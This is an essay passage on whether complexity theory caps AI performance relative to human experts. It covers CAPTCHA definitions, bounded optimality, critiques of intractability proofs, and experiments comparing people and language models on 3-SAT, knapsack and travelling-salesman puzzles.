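The researchers carried out the 1,024-bit attack in about 1,380 core-years, according to Хакер. That is roughly 360 to 720 times less computation than factoring requires, whereas the table implies a factor of 2^15, or about 33,000. A "step" evidently represents different amounts of work in the two columns, so a difference of a few bits between two estimates may mean little.

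*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind improved the best known attack on some padded 1,024-bit signatures by a factor of 1,600, or more than ten bits. Later that month, a rumour spread that an AI lab had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Hindustan Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reports that no lab had claimed this and that experts were sceptical. A published bit count is little help in judging such a rumour because it reflects only published attacks.

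Better theory doesn't always improve concrete running-time estimates. Mathematicians have never fully proved how fast the number field sieve runs, and the best proven upper bound on the running time of any factoring method dated from 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes a claimed proof, by Google's Cogentic system, of a bound that grows more slowly. Even if the proof holds, the new bound's constant is so large that it is lower than the old bound only for numbers with trillions of digits, ignoring smaller terms.

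### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer can generate and grade, that most people pass and that current programs fail, such as reading a distorted word. The paper that set out its theory, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, applied the cryptographers' way of thinking to tasks that people find easy. It contains these definitions:

- An *AI problem* is a triple (*S*, *D*, *f*), in which *S* is a set of instances, *D* is a probability distribution over them and *f* gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of people, however small, must answer random instances correctly with probability above *δ*.
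- The problem is *(δ, τ)-solved* if some program answers random instances correctly with probability at least *δ* and never takes longer than *τ*.
- The problem is *(δ, τ)-hard* if no current program does this and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.
- A test is *(α, β)-human executable* if at least a share *α* of the human population passes it with probability greater than *β*.
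- An *(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA* is an (*α*, *β*)-human executable test with one more property. Any program that passes it with probability above *η* could serve as part of a program that solves some (*δ*, *τ*)-hard AI problem.

Suppose the AI problem is reading words under a published set of distortions. The best program reads 10% of the words when given one second for each, and researchers agree that reaching 50% in that time would be hard. The problem is then (0.5, 1 second)-hard. If 95% of people read more than 90% of the words, a test that shows one word is a (0.95, 0.9, 0.5)-CAPTCHA.

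Researchers have to agree on what is hard because they cannot prove it. If the human brain works mechanically, as von Ahn and colleagues assume, it is a program that passes the test, so nobody can prove that no program passes. Researchers can only give evidence that such a program is difficult to write. Von Ahn and colleagues compare their assumption of difficulty with the cryptographers' assumption that nobody can factor numbers of a certain size. They admit that their assumption is more questionable than P ≠ NP, since many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

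Cryptographers can respond to a better attack by using a longer key. AI problems have no equivalent of key length, but the tester can repeat the test. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. A person who reads 90% of words correctly passes twice in a row only 81% of the time, so it is better to show three words and require at least two correct answers. The person then passes 97% of the time and the program 3%.

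Repetition helps much less once programs improve. The 2003 paper already mentions a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik that passed Yahoo!'s distorted-word test about 80% of the time. It would pass the two-out-of-three version 90% of the time. To tell it apart from a person who reads 90% of words, with a 5% chance of error either way, a website would have to show roughly 130 words. If a program reads as well as the person, repetition can't tell them apart.

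Programs have since outperformed people on these tests. *Video CAPTCHAs* mentions success rates of up to 60% against the test that protected Microsoft's Hotmail. Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, found that people took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got 50% to 84% right, while published programs took less than a second and got over 99% right. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported solving all the picture puzzles they tried from Google's widely used system. They also found evidence that the system relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, which are unrelated to how hard the pictures are.

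The definitions fit this history well because, under them, a problem is hard only relative to current programs. Evaluators can measure *α* and *β* by testing people and *δ* and *τ* by running programs. They could also replace the general population with radiologists and the distorted words with scans. But the definition of an AI problem puts no limit on how long people may take, even if they would have to live hundreds of years to finish. A comparison with radiologists would therefore need a time limit for the radiologists as well as the programs.

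### Counting human and machine effort separately

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) defines a *human-assisted Turing machine*, a theoretical computer that can also ask a person questions. It measures the work a procedure requires as a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the human's work and Φ_M is the machine's. Shahaf and Amir wanted this to make progress in AI measurable, because a better program should leave less for the person to do.

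Suppose a photographer wants 1,000 pictures ranked from best to worst, and the computer can't judge pictures but can ask her which of two is better. Asking about every pair would take 499,500 questions. A standard sorting method needs at most about 10,000, because it works out most of the order from earlier answers. The human's work can be measured by counting the questions she answers, and theorists can prove limits on that number just as they do for machine steps.

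Measuring both the person's time and the computer's doesn't always give a ranking of programs. If one program asks the photographer 8,000 questions and another asks 5,000 but runs for a week, somebody has to decide how to weigh her time against the computer's. The choice of questions matters even more. In the simplest version of the model, each question takes the person one step, whether it is "Which picture is better?" or "Is this theorem true?" A program that passes the whole job to her in a single question then looks extremely efficient. To avoid this, an evaluator has to know beforehand how long people take to answer each kind of question, which is much of what a comparison with experts is supposed to find out.

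### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian started from the machine's limits in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfectly rational agent always chooses the best action, however much calculation that takes. No real machine can do this, so they asked for the best program that a particular machine can run. A program *l* is *bounded optimal* for a machine *M*, an environment *E* and a measure of success *U* if no other program that fits on *M* has a higher expected score:

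*l*_opt = argmax over *l* in *L*_M of *V*(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*, *U*)

*L*_M is the set of programs the machine *M* can hold, Agent(*l*, *M*) is the behaviour that results from running program *l* on *M*, and *V* is the expected value of that behaviour.

Their main illustration was a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. Suppose a letter passes every second. One program reads a postcode in half a second and gets 90% right, and another takes two seconds and gets 98% right. The first is better here, because each letter has gone before the second program finishes reading it. On a computer four times as fast, the second program would take half a second and become the better one. How good each program is therefore depends on the speed of the computer and how quickly the letters pass.

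An evaluator can easily measure how a given program scores on a given machine, but finding the best program is much harder. A memory of only 1,000 bytes can hold any of 2^8,000 different programs, far too many to test. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, on sufficiently hard instances, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine. They proved that some simple kinds of program meet this standard. However, the constant may be large, and a program that needs a machine 50 times faster to match others would be no use for a job such as sorting mail.

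Bounded optimality compares programs on one machine, so it doesn't rank tasks by difficulty. Applying it to dispatchers would also require describing the human brain as a machine with a known set of possible programs, which nobody can do yet. The concept still shows that a system's score on a fixed budget is a lower limit on what the same hardware could achieve with better software.

### The difficulty of a single instance

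Worst-case theory cannot call a single instance hard, because a program can simply print a stored answer. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for the storage. The *Kt complexity* of a string *x* is the smallest possible value of

|*p*| + log₂ *t*

where *p* is any program that prints *x*, |*p*| is its length in bits and *t* is the number of steps it takes. Suppose a 20-bit program prints a certain pattern in 1,024 steps. Its cost is 20 + 10 = 30. Another program stores the whole pattern and prints it in 64 steps, but is 60 bits long, so it costs 66. If no program does better than the first, the pattern has a Kt complexity of 30.

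The result is closely related to bits of security. Someone who writes programs by tossing coins has a 2^−20 probability of producing a particular 20-bit program. Running it takes 2^10 steps, and dividing the number of steps by that probability gives 2^30, or 30 bits.

An older measure, Kolmogorov complexity, counts only the length of the program, and no algorithm can compute it for every string. Kt is computable because the search can drop any program that has run long enough to give a higher value than printing *x* directly. But the search time grows exponentially with the value, so exact calculation is practical only for short and simple patterns. The value also depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for "next letter of the alphabet" gives some patterns much lower values than they have in a language without one.

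In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo used a variant of Kt to build intelligence tests called C-tests, in which the solver continues a series of letters. The series *a, d, g, j* continues with *m* and has a calculated difficulty of 9. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* continues with *g* and has a difficulty of 12, because it alternates between a sequence that runs backwards and one that skips every second letter. The score measures the complexity of the pattern rather than of the answer, which is always a single letter. He excluded any series with a rival explanation that was about as simple, so that each puzzle had one defensible answer.

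People who took the tests succeeded less often as the calculated difficulty rose, and their results broadly matched their scores on a conventional IQ test. So for this narrow kind of puzzle, a formula that used no data about people predicted what people would find hard. But published IQ tests contain many similar puzzles, and in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than a thousand lines that scored close to the human average on several of these tests, though it could do almost nothing else.

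Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later designed tests in which the solver acts in a small artificial world and learns from rewards. The complexity of the world sets the difficulty. In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a version of these tests to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error. The two scored about the same. Because people can do much that Q-learning cannot, the researchers questioned the test, including how it chose its worlds.

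## Whether hardness theorems cap AI relative to human experts

Hardness theorems might set a ceiling on what any solver, human or machine, can do, but that ceiling would keep AI from getting far ahead of experts only if experts already work close to it. Suppose no program could ever find the shortest route through more than 60 addresses in half an hour. A program could then beat dispatchers who can handle 55 addresses by at most five, but it might beat dispatchers who can handle only 12 by 48. Anyone who uses complexity theory to argue that AI won't far surpass experts therefore has to show both where the ceiling is and how close experts are to it.

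### Hard problems as a box

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, argues that hardness theorems cap AI in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), an essay on an investment firm's website. He writes that warnings about superintelligent AI depend on a word with no technical definition. Nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" or calculate its limits, and abbreviations such as AGI only make it sound more precise. Hardness has a technical definition, and a hardness theorem covers every algorithm that any mind could devise.

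Adams concludes that hard problems limit every solver. Engineers could use them to build barriers around AI, just as cryptographers design codes that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem. Even without such barriers, he expects AI systems to run into naturally occurring hard problems, as people do. He doesn't claim to have worked out how to turn cryptography into AI safety. He mainly wants anyone who proposes nationalising the industry or banning whole branches of research to offer an argument as rigorous as complexity theory.

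If P ≠ NP, there are good grounds for expecting a ceiling on AI performance, at least for exact solutions to the worst instances. But two solvers facing the same hard problem can still differ greatly in the size of instance they can handle. Aaronson made a similar point in a passage quoted by Gwern in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He argued that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all ordinary digital computers and plausibly to human brains too, so it gives no information about the difference between them. Robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-complete problems efficiently, he wrote, if they had better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution.

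Encryption separates solvers who have the key from those who don't, so an expert without the key can't decrypt the message any more than the AI can. The barrier also fails if an attacker can avoid the hard problem, as researchers did in 2026 when they forged some RSA signatures without factoring anything. Gwern lists many other ways round it, several from the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency. The agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them and tapped the private cables between data centres. In Gwern's view, the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

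### Faster machines and runaway growth

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used complexity theory to argue against the idea of a *technological singularity*. He defined this as the point when a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. One of his six objections was that even exponential improvement is too slow for some problems.

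If computers double in speed every year, a program that needs 2^*n* steps for *n* cities can handle one more city each year. For a program that needs *n*! steps, going from 20 cities to 21 takes more than four years of these speedups, because the extra city multiplies the work by 21.

Walsh acknowledged that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI often relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he argued that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problems well. The travelling-salesman problem with arbitrary distances is an example if P ≠ NP, because finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

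Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He disputed only runaway growth, and did not mean to show that AI will stay close to human level. His argument even suggests that the gap would widen, because a program that can handle one more city each year keeps moving further ahead of human dispatchers, who don't double in speed every year.

In an article that Gwern quotes, the writer Ramez Naam tried to estimate the slowdown. Naam supposed that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure apparently comes from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70% of 2. Gwern replies that this makes no sense, because the AI could match itself by making a copy. He also objects that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation.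 Each improvement may take more computation than the last, but an AI that can get more computers may be able to supply it.

### From hard problems to small advantages

Gwern breaks the general argument against powerful AI into steps. The five premises that matter most are roughly these:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the inputs are small.
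3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Premises 1 to 3 would limit the gap between AI and experts, and premises 4 and 5 would make any remaining gap unimportant. Gwern considers all five questionable or false.

He rejects premise 1 because the proofs usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which few people need. By 2007, researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also change the task. A warehouse owner whose robots navigate worse than human workers can paint white lines on the floor for the robots to follow.

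Gwern disputes premise 3 because complexity classes ignore constant factors. Specialised chips and careful programming can make a program several orders of magnitude faster, and a large company can run it on millions of processors. He argues that if this doubles the size of the inputs the program can handle, the advantage is not slight. But for an algorithm that takes 2^*n* steps, going from 46 cities to 92 would require about 70 trillion times as much computation. Extra hardware therefore helps much less with exact answers to exponential problems than he suggests.

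A bigger weakness of premise 3 is its assumption that all agents start with similar capabilities. A person who does one step a second can finish a 2^*n* search within half an hour for *n* = 10. A machine that does a billion steps a second can finish one for *n* = 40 in the same time. Both face the same exponential growth, yet the machine handles an input four times as long. If it also uses a better algorithm or accepts an approximate answer, the gap may be far larger.

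To show why premises 4 and 5 fail, Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the program Komodo's 2016 rating of about 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that cut the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes would gain a major advantage over its rivals, because profit margins in the business are only a few percent. These examples all involve competition, though, and a parcel firm with no rivals may save only about 1% of its fuel by using a route that is 1% shorter.

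Gwern also responds to Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, who had argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics will never run out of work because some problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. In the same passage, Myhrvold gave chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes. Both games are computationally hard in the sense he meant, yet programs far surpass people at both.

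These replies show that hardness theorems permit a large gap between AI and human experts, but they don't establish whether one exists in a particular profession. Gwern accepts that setting limits on AI would take a much more detailed analysis of tasks, resources and consequences.

### Abilities that might be special to people

Complexity theory could limit AI's lead over experts if people could efficiently do something that computers can't, but Aaronson finds little reason to believe they can. If people could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, they should also be able to factor enormous numbers, and computers are clearly better at that. He even doubts that people can efficiently solve every problem in P without help. For example, testing whether a large number is prime is in P, but hardly anyone could do it without pencil and paper.

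He describes two ways people might still have an advantage. One is that talents such as writing poetry may be unrelated to the mathematical problems theorists study, so that a fast method for either would not help with the other. In that case, no efficient program could even recognise great poetry, because if one could, composing it would be a problem in NP. People therefore cannot have this kind of advantage on tasks that a computer can grade quickly.

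The other possibility is that people are better at instances with some large-scale pattern. For example, a person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. If the question is written as a logical formula, large classes of satisfiability algorithms take exponential time to reach the same answer, because they try one arrangement after another. But a program that counts the pigeons can also answer quickly. Aaronson says that anyone who relies on this human advantage has to explain what kind of pattern is involved and why no efficient program could ever detect it.

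Aaronson also considers the conjecture that any program able to pass for a person in conversation needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Such a result would limit AI without limiting people. He sees little hope of proving it when nobody can yet prove even that P ≠ NP. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested another version to him, in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources.

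### The claim that human-like AI is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have found a proof along the lines Kalai suggested. They write that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". The Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gives a narrower version, in which learning even an approximate model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard without additional assumptions about the class of models.

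The proof imagines an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the problem she has to solve, which van Rooij and colleagues call *AI-by-Learning*. She can draw examples from a distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation *s* and what a person did in it. She also has a size limit *K*, and has to find a program *A* no longer than *K* for which

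Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*_s] ≥ |*B*_s| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*_s is the set of acceptable behaviours in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. She must find such a program with probability at least *δ*(*n*). Both *δ* and *ε* can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*.

This is a low standard. Suppose there are ten possible behaviours in every situation and two of them are acceptable, so a program that chooses at random succeeds 20% of the time. If *n* is 100 and *ε* is 1/*n*, Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 21% of the time. It would be striking if even this were intractable for human behaviour.

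To show that it is, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction from *Perfect-vs-Chance*. In this problem, a solver receives samples, each a string of *n* bits plus one extra bit. The solver is guaranteed that either some efficient program of size at most *k* always predicts the extra bit correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to decide which is true. Computer scientists had already proved this problem intractable, assuming that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms.

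Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could run it on these samples, treating each string as a situation and the extra bit as the behaviour, and then test the program it produced on fresh samples. If the program was right noticeably more than half the time, a perfect program would have to exist. If many attempts failed to produce a program that accurate, a perfect one would almost certainly not exist. Dr. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so no such method can exist.

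Guerzhoy objects that *D* changes meaning during the argument. It is first the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behaviour may fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction doesn't work. If the method has to work for every efficiently samplable distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned efficiently, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

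He supports the objection by replacing human behaviour in the proof with labelled photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that computers can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Computers have been able to do this since 2012. The proof would even show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij has emphasised that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that these still include many distributions unrelated to human behaviour, such as the output of cryptographic functions designed to look random. Human behaviour is highly structured, so someone predicting chess players' moves, for example, can rule out every illegal move beforehand.

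One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can do cryptographic calculations by hand, so human behaviour includes some data that is impossible to learn from. Guerzhoy replies that people would need pen and paper for this. Learning may become easy if the examples include their written steps, but without those steps the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. A repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods designed around a particular kind of data, as some neural networks are for images.

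The objection refutes the proof, but it doesn't show that human cognition is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it is. Even a correct proof would limit only how well AI can learn to behave like people. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing like any of them. The theorem would therefore limit AI relative to experts only in work where success means doing what a person would do.

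### Proof search and the results of 2026

Mathematics is the expert work to which complexity theory applies most directly, because a computer can check a fully formal proof step by step. Dean and Naibo argue in three steps that AI won't make it much easier to settle open questions:

- Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding whether a statement follows from accepted axioms is an accurate measure of how difficult this is.
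- For a wide range of axioms, that complexity is very high. If the axioms are strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can decide every statement.
- When a problem has such high complexity, no computer that people can build and use will be able to solve arbitrary instances of it.

The argument updates one that James Lighthill and Michael Rabin made in the 1970s. Dean and Naibo say that open questions will stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason as for people, so the argument implies a limit on every solver. They also predict that AI's influence on mathematics will be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", but this doesn't follow from such a limit alone. A system that settled in a week what takes mathematicians a century would transform the field even if infinitely many questions remained out of its reach.

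They base the prediction largely on three successes of automated methods:

- In the 1990s, William McCune's program EQP settled a question that had been open since the 1930s, about whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The successful run took eight days and produced a proof of 13 lines. A mathematician had already reduced the question to a simpler one.
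- In 2016, Marijn Heule and colleagues used a satisfiability program to study colourings of the whole numbers in red and blue. They wanted to avoid having three numbers of the same colour with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up more than 200 terabytes.
- FunSearch, a system from 2023, looked for large sets of points with no three in a line, in a particular eight-dimensional grid. A language model wrote short programs for building such sets, and the best programs became examples for its next attempts. After about 2.5 million rounds, it found a set of 512 points. The previous record was 496.

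According to Dean and Naibo, all three methods used brute force, meaning that they generated candidates and tested them. The questions also had a simple logical form, since each was about whether something exists, such as a proof or a large enough set of points, and finding one example was enough. Many famous open questions are about all numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A search could refute the conjecture by finding a counterexample, but checking individual numbers could never prove it.

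This difference in logical form is real but a poor guide to difficulty. "Every number is smaller than the next one" is also a statement about all numbers, and its proof is trivial. Dean and Naibo offer the link between logical form and difficulty only as a hypothesis worth taking seriously. They also use "brute force" very broadly. The grid in the FunSearch example has more than 10^1975 possible sets of points, but the system needed only 2.5 million rounds. If that is brute force, the label also fits a mathematician who tries one idea after another and checks each.

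When they wrote, in 2024, they knew of no famous open question that a computer could reasonably take the credit for settling. They accepted that such a result would raise doubts about whether their argument was relevant. Some of the results that AI companies announced in 2026 have a different form from their three examples. One is the factoring bound from Google's Cogentic system. If the claimed proof is correct, the bound applies to all sufficiently large numbers, so nobody could have established it by checking examples. (High scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, are weaker evidence against Dean and Naibo, because most of the problems have answers that mathematicians already know.)

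Dean and Naibo could reply that the bound is much less famous than Goldbach's conjecture. They could also say that the system may still have used brute force, since a program can in principle find any provable theorem by searching through all possible proofs. But then brute force could settle any question that has a proof, which would remove the limit they wanted to set.

New proofs, however many, can't refute the theorems behind Dean and Naibo's argument, because those theorems concern arbitrary statements and each proof settles only one. For the same reason, the theorems don't show how many of the questions mathematicians care about are within AI's reach. Dean and Naibo recognise this problem and propose a measure of "natural case complexity" that would give more weight to the statements mathematicians are likely to ask about or find important. Rabin saw the need for something similar in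 1974, but Dean and Naibo know of no systematic attempt to develop it. Until someone develops such a measure, it remains unclear whether the questions mathematicians choose are easier or harder than typical ones.

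## Experiments with people and models on puzzles of graded hardness

For some puzzles, researchers can generate random instances and calculate how hard each should be before anyone tries it. They then record how well people or programs do. Because the solvers' results don't affect the difficulty ratings, the same scale could in principle be used to measure both people and AI systems.

### Where random puzzles become hard

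Much of this work uses *3-SAT*, an NP-complete version of satisfiability in which every clause contains three variables. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 3-SAT problems rewritten as puzzles about ordering dinner. The dishes are the variables and the guests are the clauses. Each guest has three wishes, such as "order the nachos" or "don't order the pie", and is satisfied if at least one is met. The solver must find an order that satisfies every guest or report that none exists.

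When the wishes are random, whether a solution exists depends mainly on the number of guests per dish. With 100 dishes and 200 guests, almost every instance has a solution, but with 700 guests almost none does. For very large menus, the change happens abruptly at about 4.267 guests per dish. Researchers call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing.

Search programs also take longest near this ratio. When there are few guests, many orders work, so a program soon finds one. When there are many guests, a few choices can already disappoint somebody, so the program can reject whole groups of orders early. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, and a bad order may look fine until the program has chosen most of the dishes. Instances with the same number of dishes can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

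With a small menu, solutions disappear quickly as guests are added. A random order has a one in eight chance of meeting none of a guest's three wishes, so it satisfies all *m* guests with probability (7/8)^*m*. Five dishes allow 32 orders, and on average 32 × (7/8)^*m* of them satisfy everyone. That is about 8.4 orders for 10 guests, 1.3 for 24 and 0.3 for 35.

### People packing knapsacks

In the *knapsack problem*, another NP-hard problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the solver has to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight instances, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. The instances had 10 or 12 items, according to *Not so smart?*, a later study that reused them.

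People found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts. The success rate ranged from under 3% on the hardest instance to 74% on the easiest. The researchers estimated that random search would have succeeded about 10% of the time.

Murawski and Bossaerts used a measure called *Sahni-k* to predict which instances people would find hard. It is the smallest number of items a solver has to choose by trial and error before the greedy method, which packs the items with the most value per kilogram first, can correctly choose the rest. *Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (Yadav, Sardina and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a weight limit of 12 and four items that weigh 2, 5, 8 and 4 and are worth 3, 2, 6 and 9. The greedy method takes the item of weight 4, then the one of weight 2, skips the one of weight 8, which no longer fits, and adds the one of weight 5, for a total value of 14. The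 best selection, the items of weight 4 and 8, is worth 15. A solver who packs the item of weight 8 first and then continues greedily will find it, so this instance has a Sahni-k of 1.

People succeeded less often when Sahni-k was higher and when there were more items or possible selections. The size of the table that dynamic programming would need had no significant effect. The researchers had expected this because the table is too large for human working memory. How well a measure of hardness predicts performance thus depends on which methods the solver can use. Eight instances are too few to separate the measures reliably. An earlier study of 124 people also found that success fell as Sahni-k rose, but it used the same eight instances, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for other knapsacks.

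The definition of success mattered even more. People's selections averaged 97.4% of the best possible value, compared with 85.3% for a randomly filled knapsack. They came closest to the best value on the instances where they found the best selection least often (correlation 0.84). An instance that is among the hardest when only the best answer counts can therefore be among the easiest when a good answer is enough.

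More time would probably not have helped people much, since they submitted 97.5% of their attempts before the time limit, and those who spent longer were no more likely to find the best selection. Pooling their answers would have helped a great deal. One person examined 3.6% of the possible selections on average, while all 20 together examined 42.1%. At least one person solved each of the eight instances, so keeping only the most valuable answer to each would have solved them all.

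### The same measure on three puzzles

Sahni-k is based on one particular method and applies only to knapsacks, whereas a measure based on phase transitions can be used for many problems. For knapsacks, researchers use a yes-or-no version in which the solver decides whether any selection within the weight limit reaches a target value. Yadav and colleagues found that such instances also change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable as the target rises or the weight limit falls. Two programs with different search methods took longest near the transition, and people also spent the most time there.

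In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in other problems. They gave 24 people 64 instances each of 3-SAT and another 23 people 72 instances each of the travelling-salesman problem, then compared the results with their 2021 knapsack experiment. In the 3-SAT task, people set numbered switches to try to turn on every light bulb on the screen. In the travelling-salesman task, they decided whether a route through all the cities could stay within a stated length.

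Half the instances were near the threshold, which for five variables was 4.8 clauses per variable instead of 4.267. The others had far fewer or far more constraints. People did worse near the threshold on all three puzzles:

| Puzzle | Size | Time limit | Average accuracy | Reduction in the odds of a correct answer near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 8.2 times |
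| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 3.8 times |
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 4.9 times |

For example, someone who gets 95% of the easy travelling-salesman instances right has odds of 19 to 1. Dividing those odds by 8.2 gives about 2.3 to 1, or 70% accuracy. People also spent about 5 seconds longer on the hard travelling-salesman instances and 16 seconds longer on the hard 3-SAT ones. The average accuracies are much less informative, because the researchers used pilot tests to choose instance sizes and time limits that would give about 85% accuracy in the two new experiments.

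The threshold describes a group of random instances, so Franco and colleagues also measured the difficulty of individual ones, using the difference between the target and the best achievable result, adjusted for the scale of the puzzle. If the best selection for a knapsack is worth 60, a target of 61 is much harder to judge than a target of 90, though the answer to both is "no". This measure explained 74% of the variation in average accuracy between travelling-salesman instances, 47% for knapsacks and 17% for 3-SAT. It works poorly for 3-SAT partly because it gives every solvable formula a value of zero.

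Search programs solve heavily constrained 3-SAT instances easily, but people spent about 8 seconds longer on them than on instances near the threshold, though they answered more accurately. They probably took longer because they had 35 clauses to read instead of 24. A scale based on human time would therefore rank these instances differently from one based on human accuracy.

### Near-optimal routes

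Earlier experiments had made the travelling-salesman problem look easy for people. Carruthers, Masson and Stege summarise recent studies as showing that people can find near-optimal tours in time that grows almost in proportion to the number of cities. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, suggested two explanations, that only a small share of instances may be hard and that people may use rules of thumb that improve the parts of a route most likely to be wasteful.

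These results are compatible with the mistakes people made near the threshold. Suppose the shortest route is 100 miles and someone finds one of 104. She can correctly say that a route within 130 miles exists. But if the limit is 102 miles, the same route may lead her to wrongly answer "no". That mistake would matter little to a parcel firm that only wants a short route.

### Language models on 3-SAT

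Hazra and colleagues tested five language models on a pool of about 5,000 formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas with very few or very many clauses. Near the threshold, their accuracy at finding a solution or reporting that none existed fell to about 10%. DeepSeek R1, which its developers had trained to reason at length before answering, did better near the threshold than the others did on the easy formulas.

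All five models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures don't measure what current systems can do. They are also weak evidence about the limits of computation, because the models without long reasoning failed at a search that is trivial for conventional software. Ten variables allow only 1,024 combinations, which a simple program can check in a fraction of a second, and ordinary solvers handle thousands of variables.

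A model may be able to solve the easy instances without much reasoning. Long lists of random clauses usually have no solution, so a model could learn to answer "impossible" whenever the list is long. R1's written reasoning looked more like a real search. R1 made provisional choices, followed their consequences and went back when they led to a contradiction. It also lost track of clauses and sometimes stopped before trying every branch. Its search was less orderly when the puzzle was about food than when it was a list of numbers, although the mathematics was the same.

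R1 scored almost perfectly on 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, two restricted versions of SAT that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. This fits the theoretical ranking, but the formulas were too small to show how difficulty grows with size. A simpler explanation is that one choice in these versions often forces the next, leaving less to search.

### Long answers and hard searches

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a similar but much more widely discussed test, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They made four puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or travellers who had to cross a river. They compared paired models with and without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1 and V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did about as well or better. Long reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero on the largest ones.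 The researchers concluded that both kinds ultimately face the same basic limits.

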